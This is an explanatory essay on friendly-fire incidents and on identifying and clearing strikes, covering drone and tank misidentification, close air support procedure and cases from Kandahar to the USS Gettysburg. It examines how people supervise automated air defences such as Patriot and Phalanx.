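Mistaking an enemy for a friend can be just as deadly. On 28 January 2024, a drone struck Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites two unnamed US officials, who said the day after the attack that, according to preliminary accounts, the defenders may have confused the attacker with an American drone. The attacker approached at low altitude while the American drone was returning to base, and nobody tried to shoot the attacker down.

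If it is right, the defenders relied on evidence that is usually good, since a drone that approaches when one is due home is probably friendly. Suppose a base expects six drones a day and treats any drone that arrives within ten minutes of a scheduled time as friendly. If these 20-minute periods don't overlap, they cover two hours of the day, so an attack at a random time has about an 8 per cent chance of falling inside one. An enemy who has watched the base can time an attack to fall inside one.

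The crew can also count the drones. If one is due and two are approaching, at least one is unaccounted for. This works only if the radar shows both and the crew notices the second. Tracking the base's own drones better would be safer than firing at every unexpected one, since some friendly drones return early or late.

### What image recognition adds

Image-recognition software learns patterns from labelled pictures, then searches for the same patterns in camera footage. It can process every frame without fatigue, and it can run aboard a drone after jamming has cut the drone's link to its operator. If only one side uses a particular vehicle model, recognising the model may be enough to identify the side.

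When both sides use the same equipment, even perfect recognition of models tells a crew very little. Imagine that 60 per cent of enemy tanks and 50 per cent of friendly tanks in an area are T-72s, and that a tank there is equally likely to belong to either side. The software correctly recognises a T-72. The probability that it is hostile rises only from 50 per cent to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.50) = 55 per cent.

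If only 5 per cent of friendly tanks were T-72s, the same recognition would raise the probability that the tank is an enemy to 92 per cent. The software is equally accurate in both cases, and its confidence score may be 99 per cent in both. But the score refers to the model of tank, and a commander who reads it as the probability of an enemy will be badly wrong in the first case.

Designers can also train software to judge which side a vehicle belongs to from painted symbols, added armour or radio antennas. These clues can help, but soldiers often change them and improvise repairs. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample developers use to build and test a system. That sample might not include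 a friendly tank with a new type of anti-drone cage, and an enemy can copy the features the software associates with friends.

Extra pictures don't necessarily provide extra evidence. If software mistakes a friendly vehicle's cage for an enemy design, it may repeat the mistake in the next hundred frames, and ten drones running the same software may all make it too. A human observer can bring different knowledge, but only if they can see the vehicle well enough and don't simply accept the software's label.

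Armed forces do not appear to have published figures for 2025 or 2026 on how often such software confuses friendly and hostile vehicles in combat. A commander would need to know the share of friendly vehicles that the software labels hostile, measured separately for models that both sides use, and the ratio of friendly to hostile vehicles where he or she plans to use it. A general accuracy score would not provide either figure. The tests would also need to include vehicles with mud, damage and recent modifications.

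Unmanned vehicles have one advantage over crewed ones in identifying targets, because they can be put at greater risk. According to Brookings, Lewis suggests using this to let them wait or move closer before anyone decides to fire. With the camera described earlier, moving from 2.9 to 1.8 kilometres away could be enough to tell one model of tank from another. If both sides drive that model, the vehicle may have to get close enough to detect a strip of tape on the turret, and it must also be given the colour its own side is using that day.

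## Clearing a strike close to friendly troops

After a crew has identified its target, someone must still check that the shot will not hit friendly forces or protected objects. This check, called *clearance of fires*, is hardest when the troops asking for help are a few hundred metres from the enemy and the people firing can't see either group.

### Clearing artillery

Suppose an infantry company in a village comes under fire from a farmhouse 700 metres to the north. Its observer radios a battery of guns 12 kilometres away. He gives the farmhouse's grid reference, describes the target and says how he wants the guns to fire. A soldier at the battery reads each part back, and the observer corrects any mistakes.

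While the battery calculates its aim, staff at headquarters plot the farmhouse on their map and check for friendly units nearby, restrictions on fire there, and aircraft in the shells' path. If the farmhouse is across a unit boundary, they check with the neighbouring unit. The commander responsible for the ground where the shells will land, or an officer acting for him, then permits or refuses the mission.

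Some headquarters announce the target by radio and clear the strike if no unit objects. This saves time, but the headquarters can't distinguish a unit whose radio has failed from one with nobody near the target.

The observer watches the first shell land and corrects the aim. If friendly troops are close, he starts on the far side of the target from them and brings the fire nearer in steps of 100 metres or less. Anyone who sees a danger can call "check firing", and the guns stop. A pilot with two large bombs can't correct his aim in small steps, so he and the controller on the ground have to find their mistakes by talking before the first bomb falls.

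### What the controller and the pilot tell each other

*Close air support* is air attack on enemies close to friendly troops. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), each mission must be integrated in detail with the fire and movement of those troops. A *joint terminal attack controller* directs the aircraft. American doctrine first defined that title in 2003, and earlier strikes used "forward air controllers".

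Controlling the final stage of an air attack requires a separate qualification. Under NATO's *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022), an ordinary forward observer may call for and adjust supporting fire but is not considered qualified for this role.

If the company in the village gets an aircraft instead of artillery, the controller first tells the pilot where the friendly troops are and what the enemy is doing. He then reads out a standard nine-line briefing. The first three lines give a starting point, a heading and the distance to the target. The next three give the target's elevation, description and location. Line 7 gives his method of marking the target, such as smoke or a laser, line 8 the position of the nearest friendly troops, and line 9 the direction in which the pilot should leave. The controller adds any restrictions, such as an attack heading that keeps the aircraft from flying over the village.

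In the *readback*, the pilot repeats the items that are most dangerous to get wrong, including the elevation, the target's location and the restrictions. A ten-digit grid reference has five digits for each direction and locates a point to the nearest metre. A wrong last digit in either half moves the point by at most nine metres, but a wrong third digit can move it by up to 900 metres. Elevation matters because a guided bomb comes down at an angle. A bomb falling at 60 degrees from the horizontal towards a point that is 50 metres too high or too low lands about 29 metres off.

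A correct readback shows that the pilot heard the number correctly, but not that the number belongs to the farmhouse. The controller and the pilot therefore *correlate* what they see, starting with a feature both can recognise, such as a bend in the river, and working towards the target. A careful controller asks what is on the farmhouse roof rather than whether the pilot can see a chimney, because a pilot looking at the wrong house could easily answer yes. The controller and pilot go through the friendly positions in the same way. If their descriptions don't match, they start again.

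The ground commander has to approve the strike. When the aircraft turns towards the target, the pilot reports that he is attacking and from which direction. If everything still looks right, the controller says "cleared hot", and the pilot may release the weapon only after hearing this. Either the controller or the pilot can call "abort" instead.

### Three types of control

The controller also chooses how closely to supervise the attack:

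| Type | What the controller must see | What he approves | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aircraft and the target, on every attack | Each attack | He needs to judge by eye where the aircraft is pointing |
| 2 | He need not see both, and may rely on an observer or a sensor | Each attack | At night, in cloud, or when the aircraft is too high to see |
| 3 | He need not see either, and may rely on an observer or a sensor | Several attacks within limits he sets | The risk to friendly troops is low and the crew needs freedom, for example against scattered vehicles |

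Under Type 3, the controller says "cleared to engage", and the crew can then attack repeatedly without asking each time. He still needs to know where friendly troops are before giving clearance.

Type 1 control is the strictest, but it works best against errors the controller can see. If a pilot is about to drop an unguided bomb while heading toward a village instead of the target, the controller can stop him. A satellite-guided bomb steers itself to its coordinates, which may be wrong even when the aircraft's heading is correct.

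Close control can also waste time. *Putting the Enemy Back in CAS*, by Brady, a US Air Force major, describes a strike on a convoy in the war against Islamic State. The nearest friendly troops were 40 kilometres away, yet someone hundreds of kilometres from the target still controlled the strike by satellite radio under Type 2. Brady considers this a misuse of procedures designed for close combat, since there was no risk of fratricide.

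### Danger close

*Danger close* is a warning that friendly troops are near enough to the target for the weapon to injure them even if it works properly. For artillery and mortars, it usually applies within 600 metres of the target. For aircraft, American doctrine has set the distance separately for each weapon, at the point where a soldier has a 0.1 per cent chance of being incapacitated.

Inside that distance, the ground commander must personally accept the risk, and the controller passes the commander's initials to the pilot. If 30 soldiers are at the limit, one bomb will incapacitate 0.03 of them on average. The risk rises quickly at shorter distances. A commander may reasonably accept it if the enemy is about to overrun his position and would kill far more of his soldiers than the bomb would.

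By initialling, he accepts the risk from the ordinary spread of a weapon aimed at the enemy. The 0.1 per cent figure assumes that the target is hostile and the friendly troops are where he thinks they are, and it does not apply if either assumption is wrong.

### A battery change north of Kandahar

On 5 December 2001, an Air Force controller in Afghanistan used a satellite navigation receiver to calculate the coordinates of a Taliban outpost for a B-52 bomber. According to Backspace's *Friendly fire deaths traced to dead battery* (2002), which reproduces a press report, he changed the receiver's battery without realising how this would affect the display. When the receiver came back on, it showed its own position. The B-52's 2,000-pound bomb hit a command post holding American soldiers and their Afghan allies, including the country's future president, Hamid Karzai.

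This explanation came from an unnamed senior defence official. Central Command, which ran the war, had not publicly explained the mix-up when the press report appeared, so the account is plausible but less reliable than the findings of a published investigation.

Three American soldiers died. *Defense Department Report, December 5* lists five Afghans killed and 19 Americans wounded, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* lists six Afghans killed.

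The check on the target's location failed. A readback could not have caught the error if the crew received exactly the coordinates that the controller sent. Plotting those coordinates alongside the command post's position would have caught it, because the two points would have been almost in the same place. Military officials told The Christian Science Monitor that friendly troops should be at least a quarter of a mile, or 400 metres, from such a large bomb.

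### The bridge at Nasiriyah

At Nasiriyah, Iraq, on 23 March 2003, the controller was wrong about where friendly troops were. Two companies of US Marines had advanced towards a bridge on the far side of the city. B Company got stuck in mud under heavy fire and called for air support, not knowing that C Company had crossed the bridge. According to CNA, the A-10 pilots heard that there were no friendly forces north of the bridge. They attacked at least eight times over about 20 minutes. When C Company tried to retreat, B Company told the pilots not to let the retreating vehicles back across.

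The pilots therefore had wrong information about where friendly troops were, which is line 8 of the briefing. C Company could have corrected it, but communications had broken down, and the controller who cleared the attack had no contact with the company.

The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) reports that 18 Marines were killed and 17 wounded in the day's fighting. Investigators confirmed that enemy fire killed eight. They could not establish what killed the other ten, and they could conclusively attribute only one of the wounded to friendly fire. CNA's figure of at least ten friendly-fire deaths goes further than the official finding.

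Salon (2004) reports that many Marines in the ranks also distrusted an explanation that singled out one disoriented controller. The Air Force's summary also lists problematic communications and a battle plan that changed during the fighting, and it finds that the pilots acted appropriately on the information they had. Blaming the controller alone leaves out why he misunderstood the situation.

### Strobes that the aircraft could not see

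A third strike, on 9 June 2014, killed five American soldiers and one Afghan soldier in Zabul province, Afghanistan. U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014) describes the strike almost minute by minute.

A B-1B bomber was circling about 12,000 feet above a valley where troops were waiting for helicopters. At 19:49 one group came under fire, and some of its members climbed a nearby ridge to shoot back. Their sergeant joined them later. A radio call reported the move, but the people controlling the strike did not share the information effectively.

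The controller, more than a kilometre away, told the crew to look for the enemy 500 metres from the group, on a bearing of 230 degrees. The crew instead found muzzle flashes 150 metres from the group, on a bearing of 300 degrees, about 470 metres from where they had been told to look. The controller accepted the flashes as the enemy's, although they came from the soldiers on the ridge.

He tried to check by asking the crew twice whether they could see any infrared strobes, which friendly troops were carrying, and the crew said no. At least one man on the ridge had a working strobe on his helmet. But the strobes emitted light at 0.81 to 0.91 microns, and the bomber's targeting pod could not detect them because it picked up markers only between 3.3 and 5.0 microns. The pilots' night-vision goggles could pick up strobes at up to 7,000 metres, but the aircraft was more than 8,000 metres away.

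The crew's answer that they saw no strobes was not evidence of whether the men were friends or enemies, because the pod could not detect strobes. The controller and all four crew members believed it could. The crew had already watched muzzle flashes from the group's known position, so asking whether they could see strobes there might have exposed the problem.

The nine-line briefing at 20:01 was another chance to catch the error. The controller put the nearest friendly troops 300 metres west of the target, but the group's last reported position was about 140 metres southeast of the target. The crew's screen still showed that position, with a 140-metre circle around it marking the reach of bomb fragments. Six minutes later someone asked the controller to confirm the 300 metres, and he did. Nobody pointed out that the two positions conflicted.

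No one declared danger close either. The controller understood that it applied within 300 metres and required the ground commander's initials. He also believed that the distance fell to 100 metres if troops lay down or took shelter. The crew discussed danger close among themselves but not with him. A declaration would have given the commander a reason to ask exactly where his soldiers were.

The two 500-pound bombs landed at 20:21. Central Command concluded that the strike was avoidable. The Air Force later improved joint training for controllers and aircrews, according to *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018), but even then no single aircraft sensor could detect every kind of infrared strobe.

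### Why two people should look separately

The procedure works because a controller and a pilot see the same ground from different places. Each can notice something the other has missed, and repeating the details gives them several chances to find a mismatch. In 2014 much of this advantage was missing because the controller was identifying the target from the same pod video the crew was watching, which reached him intermittently on a small screen. Central Command found it unreasonable to rely on that feed alone. The controller had tried to get a trained observer to accompany another part of the force, but the supporting unit had none to spare. Drone video also misled the people controlling a 2011 Predator strike that killed two American servicemen.

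A separate observer's information helps only if it reaches the person deciding whether to strike. In February 2010, analysts watching video from a Predator drone of three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, told its crew that children were present. CNA reports that the analysts had no direct link to the American troops on the ground and that the crew's descriptions to those troops were generally more aggressive. Helicopters attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

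People can also notice a mismatch and explain it away. Five days after Nasiriyah, two A-10 pilots near Basra saw orange on some vehicles and wondered whether it was a panel marking them as friendly. They asked their controller, who replied confidently that they were well clear of friendly forces. The pilots trusted that answer over what they had seen, decided that the orange objects were rockets, and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four.

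The right to refuse therefore does little good unless people use it when they are merely uneasy. A controller who aborts whenever he has a doubt will sometimes leave soldiers without help they urgently need. But the 2014 crew took about 20 minutes to drop its bombs, and investigators could not tell whether the troops were still under effective fire by then. Taking a few minutes to resolve the 300-metre discrepancy would probably have done no harm.

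### Sending the briefing as data

With digital equipment, a controller can send the nine lines straight to an aircraft's computer, which prevents many copying errors. Both sides can also see friendly positions on a shared map. In 2014 the B-1B crew entered one target coordinate wrongly, then read the wrong number back through another aircraft, and nobody corrected it. The mistake moved one bomb by only eight metres, but an error in a different digit could have moved it much further.

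The controller wanted the bombs to land at 20:06, but the crew failed on three passes because they misunderstood the method of attack, entered data incorrectly and lost contact with the controller. A working digital link might have prevented most of these problems. But every device would have shown the same false information about the ridge, so the bombs would have killed the same six men up to 15 minutes sooner.

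Digital messages therefore reduce copying errors but can make a shared mistake harder to notice, so faster messages should not replace correlation. As an invented example, suppose that in 1,000 strikes, ten briefings contain a miscopied coordinate and five contain an accurately copied coordinate for the wrong place. By voice, the controller and pilot catch eight of the first kind and three of the second, so four errors get through. If data messages eliminate miscopying but the controller and pilot stop describing the ground to each other, all five wrong-place errors get through. If they keep describing it, only two do.

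Software could also warn a controller when a target's coordinates match his receiver's position, which might have prevented the 2001 strike. In 2014 it could have flagged that line 8 disagreed with the friendly position already stored in the aircraft. At Nasiriyah, a shared map might have shown C Company north of the bridge if its vehicles carried trackers and the network worked. But in Zabul, a map showing only the last reported position would not have shown the men on the ridge. A shared system can also spread a wrong label, as apparently happened with the Switchblade munition that a Ukrainian crew shot down in January 2026.

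Supporters of faster clearance have a good argument, because soldiers may die while staff exchange messages and the enemy may move before the shot arrives. Exercise organisers can easily measure the minutes saved. To find out whether the faster method is also safe, they should plant errors, such as a patrol that has moved 300 metres from its icon, and count how many the controllers catch with each method. The controllers should not be told which missions contain errors.

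Distance is a reasonable guide to when speed matters more. For Brady's convoy, with friendly troops 40 kilometres away, a digital message and an automatic map check would probably be enough. For the farmhouse 700 metres from the village, the controller can send the coordinates as data but should still ask the pilot what he sees on the roof.

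## Supervising automated air defence and stopping a wrong shot

The bomber crew over Zabul took about 20 minutes to drop their bombs. An air defence crew often has less than two minutes to decide, so armed forces automated air defence early. The Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile system, which the US Army fielded in 1984, can both fire on their own under human supervision. Decades of use have shown how well people can supervise such weapons.

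### Where a hundred seconds go

Suppose a ship's radar first detects an object 30 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres per second. The object will arrive in 100 seconds, but the crew can't use all of that time to decide what it is.

The captain wants to hit the object at least 3 kilometres away, because debris from a closer hit could still strike the ship. He also wants time for a second missile if the first one misses. If the ship's missiles average 900 metres per second, the schedule looks like this:

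| Seconds after detection | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 | The radar has a steady track and the computer has classified it |
| 69 | Latest launch of the first missile |
| 77 | The first missile reaches the object, 7 km from the ship |
| 87 | After ten seconds spent checking for a hit, latest launch of the second missile |
| 90 | The second missile reaches the object, 3 km from the ship |
| 100 | The object, if nothing has stopped it, reaches the ship |

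The crew therefore has 59 seconds, from the 10th to the 69th. It might repeat an IFF challenge (5 seconds), compare the track with the flight schedule (10), call the aircraft by radio and wait for an answer (15), and ask another ship (20). The captain then has nine seconds to decide, and one garbled reply could use them up.

Late detection cuts into the crew's time first, because the computer and the missile still take as long as before. If the radar detects the object at 20 kilometres, the crew has about 26 seconds, but at 12 kilometres it has none. A ballistic missile flying five times as fast would leave the crew no time even if detected at 30 kilometres. The captain can gain 18 seconds by giving up the second shot, but he then depends on the first missile hitting.

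If time runs out while the operator is confused or looking at another screen, semi-automatic mode protects a friendly aircraft because the system needs his approval to fire. Automatic mode endangers the aircraft, since the system can fire without his approval. After launch, the operator in this example has about eight more seconds to abort the first missile.

### A mode built for nuclear war

Patriot's automatic mode came from a system with a much simpler job. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that they had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

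Safeguard's logic suited a nuclear attack, in which a mistaken shot would have been a minor worry. Patriot defends lower and busier airspace, where objects are much easier to confuse. Hawley calls the automatic logic "brittle" because it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. It also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it. When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

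That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missiles left too little time for any other mode. The Army came home confident in the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the risks of automated control, but by his account it had little effect. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

### The Tornado

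On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado with two men aboard was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radars.

The classification mattered because Patriot units had no orders to fight aircraft in that war. According to the Defense Science Board, their job was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Once the computer had labelled the Tornado a missile, the strict rules about firing at aircraft no longer applied to it.

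IFF should have exposed the mistake, but the Patriot crew received no friendly reply. The British board of inquiry thought that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed without the aircraft's crew noticing. It also found that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery. The Patriot computer's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They launched, and both men in the Tornado died.

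The crew's training had given them little reason to doubt the computer. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army fitted the system to its operators, quotes a description of Patriot's culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified objects. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators did not learn about it in training.

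### An order that fired a missile

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units kept their systems in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could then select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each shot.

On 2 April this safeguard failed. Hawley's 2017 account gives the sequence:

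1. Electromagnetic interference created a false track on the radar, which the system classified as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted them to prepare to fire.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
4. Nobody aborted the missile. Near the expected target, it switched on its own seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18.

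The pilot died. The tactical director either did not know that the batteries would fire automatically or forgot under pressure. His order would have been harmless if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode.

Hawley's 2007 report and the Defense Science Board both say instead that the system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. The difference affects the remedy, because a working IFF might have revealed the aircraft if the radar was tracking a real one. If there was nothing at that position, an IFF challenge would have produced no reply, however well the F/A-18's transponder worked.

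An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crew believed it was shooting at a missile and had done what the Army trained it to do. He doubts the crew even knew for certain that it had hit an aircraft.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly pilots, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission first. Hawley thought the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. The restriction caused no harm that time because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

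In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

### Two wrong shots in eleven

The Army's often-quoted fratricide rate of 18 per cent is these two shootdowns divided by the 11 engagements that American Patriot units made during the main fighting. (Hawley's 2017 paper calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", but his earlier report counts only nine against missiles.)

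With so few shots, the figure is a very rough guide to future wars. If the 11 engagements were independent, the result would be consistent with an underlying rate from about 2 to 52 per cent.

The same crews and software did well against missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But the board criticized the "largely automatic" way of operating, with operators trained to trust the software, as suited to a heavy missile attack and not to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

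The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new displays, software and training. It also expected future wars to involve aircraft and missiles at the same time. A crew might then need to let the system fire at one track within seconds while they question another. Switching the whole battery to semi-automatic mode would not solve this, because people can't act fast enough to take part in every step of a ballistic missile engagement.

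### Monitoring as a skilled job

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how operators could be vigilant at the right moment when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the Army had misunderstood the job by treating automation as a way to reduce the skill operators needed, when supervising an automated system can require more.

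An operator who controls each step of an engagement already knows how the situation developed. A supervisor may have to work that out in seconds, after hours when nothing happened. He must notice that something is wrong, understand why the computer reached its conclusion, find other evidence and know which action will stop the shot. He also gets little practice, because the computer handles the routine cases.

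The Patriot record shows that ordinary service gives crews little practice with wrong shots. Up to 40 American fire units spent 30 days in the campaign, or at most 1,200 unit-days, and made two wrong shots. At one for every 600 unit-days, a crew would need about 20 months of such combat, on average, to experience one. Wrong classifications that didn't lead to a shot may have been more common, but a crew could learn from them only if it found out about them.

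Training therefore has to supply the difficult cases. According to Hawley, the Army's training instead concentrated on routines, such as setting up equipment and completing standard drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key control positions. Its board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley argues that an inadequately trained crew will approve whatever the computer proposes, which turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system".

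After 2003 the Army added checks on engagement decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 training was not substantially longer, and soldiers still did not stay in these jobs long enough to become truly proficient. The same kinds of mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when testers departed from the script.

Hawley wants much better training, but he also says that people are "very poor" at this kind of supervision and that it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right about human limits, training can reduce mistakes but may leave too many, so he also wants commanders to match the mode to the threat. He accepts near-autonomous operation against a large ballistic missile attack, when operators who distrust the system could slow it down and let missiles through.

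His case is stronger than most explanations given after an accident because he had written his warnings eleven years earlier. But he admits his field is much better at predicting what kinds of error will occur than when or how often, so a commander can't use his warning to estimate how many wrong shots a given amount of training would prevent.

### Guns that leave no time to object

Ships' close-in guns give a supervisor even less time to veto a shot. An early Phalanx fired about 50 rounds a second, so if a supervisor took one second to react to a wrong shot, the gun would already have fired about 50 rounds.

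In February 1991, the frigate USS *Jarrett* was near the battleship USS *Missouri* when Iraq fired an anti-ship missile. The *Missouri* released chaff, metallic strips that confuse radar. The *Jarrett*'s Phalanx gun was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the battleship. Nobody died. In June 1996, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for gunnery practice. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire while the aircraft was still within the gun's range.

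The *Jarrett*'s crew needed to keep the *Missouri* out of the gun's field of fire, and the *Yūgiri*'s crew needed to keep the gun off until the aircraft was clear, because neither crew could rely on watching the gun and correcting it.

### The Gettysburg loses track of its own jets

In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot at friendly aircraft even though it had time to ask who they were. The ship was in charge of air defence for the group around the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Its Aegis system combines radar tracks, IFF replies and other reports into one picture and can guide missiles to their targets. The Navy released a 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many of its conclusions blacked out.

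The problems began before the night of the shooting. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' finding that the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea three days before the incident. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned group exercise from ten days to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

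The ship's identification equipment had also been failing for weeks. Its IFF display sometimes showed old replies, omitted encrypted ones or did not match them with information from other ships. Link 16, a radio network on which ships and aircraft automatically share their positions and identities, kept dropping out. The crew did not properly report these faults up the chain of command.

On 21 December the carrier launched strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. The *Gettysburg* had not helped plan them, and members of its watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return. Military Times, which draws on the full investigation, reports that Link 16 then failed for about three hours in the evening. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected, and the Navy sent some of the strike aircraft to help defend the ships. The cruiser's captain, surprised by the change,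 called his superiors to voice concern. Around that time the group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

As the jets came back, the *Gettysburg* was changing its watch, and the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage because a helicopter was landing. The radar on an airborne early warning aircraft also had a fault. IFF had stopped working properly, but the new watch did not know. The crew believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The system showed the returning jets as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

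The ship fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. The two men in the first F/A-18 thought one missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet tried to outrun the other missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

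The captain, not a machine, made the decision to fire, but the machine contributed by marking two friendly jets as unknown. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failure contributed to the incident, but this is hard to reconcile with its own account of the faulty IFF and with the investigators' list of defective systems.

### What people knew but did not get across

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that some people in the strike group may have known the jets were friendly. He relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy released the investigation, so the details are less certain than the official findings.

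By his account, one operator on the *Gettysburg* had received a valid IFF reply from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter and lost track of the jet. When the radar found it again, someone labelled it a hostile missile. A second operator identified the jet from its radar emissions, but he reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier also said over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough for anyone to act.

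Eyer adds that Aegis automatically sends an IFF challenge before each shot and won't fire at a target that has given a valid encrypted reply. If so, the ship had an automatic safeguard against this mistake. But it depended on the failing IFF system, and a missing reply allowed the shot to proceed.

The official findings agree that others could have intervened. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigation's finding that people across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They failed to provide *forceful backup*, the Navy's term for speaking up about a possible error and insisting until someone deals with it.

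### Nearly five minutes without a cease-fire

At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the *Gettysburg*'s crew had called a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Military Times, for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the admiral, gave no order to stop. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went out, but people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear them. The two accounts may refer to different people and radio circuits.

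In American air defence doctrine, "cease fire" stops new launches at a target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" stops those missiles too, so it is the order an officer needs to give on learning that a missile is chasing a friendly jet.

Even a quick order might not have saved the first jet, because its crew recognised the danger only when the missile turned towards them. The second missile launched within about a minute of the first. The investigation found that the admiral should have stopped that shot, but he had only seconds to do it. The rest of the five-minute delay mainly endangered any aircraft still in the air, including the third jet.

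The admiral was supervising the cruiser much as an operator supervises a weapon in automatic mode. Under what the Navy calls *command by negation*, a subordinate commander acts on his own judgement unless his superior says no. This saves time, but the superior's silence counts as permission whether he agrees, is confused or hasn't noticed.

### Crew, automation or procurement

There are three competing explanations for these shootdowns. The simplest is *crew error*. The Navy investigation called the *Gettysburg* captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy replaced him about a month later. Hawley prefers *undisciplined automation*, in which designers automate a task and leave people to handle the rest without checking whether they can. Others emphasise *procurement*, because the services bought or kept equipment with serious faults.

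One way to compare them is to ask which changes would probably have prevented each shot. The answers below are judgements based on the published accounts:

| Change | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | First F/A-18, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF works on both sides | Probably prevented | Prevented only if the radar track was the aircraft itself | Probably prevented |
| A person must approve the shot | Not prevented, because the crew launched | Probably prevented, because the director did not mean to fire | Not prevented, because the captain chose to fire |
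| The crew checks the computer's label against other evidence | Possibly prevented, with little time and poor communications | Possibly prevented | Probably prevented |

Undisciplined automation best explains the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown. The tactical director gave a preparatory order, which led to a launch because of the system's settings. Keeping an approval step for ballistic missiles would have delayed firing, but the unit had already accepted some delay by putting its launchers on standby.

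Procurement matters more in the Tornado case, because tests and exercises had exposed both the poor IFF and the classification problem. Hawley describes military development as an "irreversible waterfall", in which most serious evaluation comes after the main design decisions. If testers find then that operators can't supervise the system, it may be too late to change it.

The *Gettysburg* also had software problems, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Eyer claims that the Navy delivered the software with serious faults and did not tell the crew. But a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and more than 30 warships had taken part in sustained combat in the region. Only the *Gettysburg* is known to have shot down a friendly jet there. The fault helps explain the mistake, but weak training and the ship's separation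 from the group probably made the crew less able to cope with it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists those weaknesses and a lack of forceful backup as contributing causes, and does not mention software.

Crew error is usually the least useful of the three explanations for preventing the next incident, because replacing a captain leaves the software, training and command arrangements unchanged. The Patriot tests support this, since later crews made the same kinds of mistake. Crew error still has some merit as an explanation in the *Gettysburg* case, because people had other evidence and did not use it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also accepted part of the blame, saying he had failed to assess the group's total risk.

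### Has supervision become nominal?

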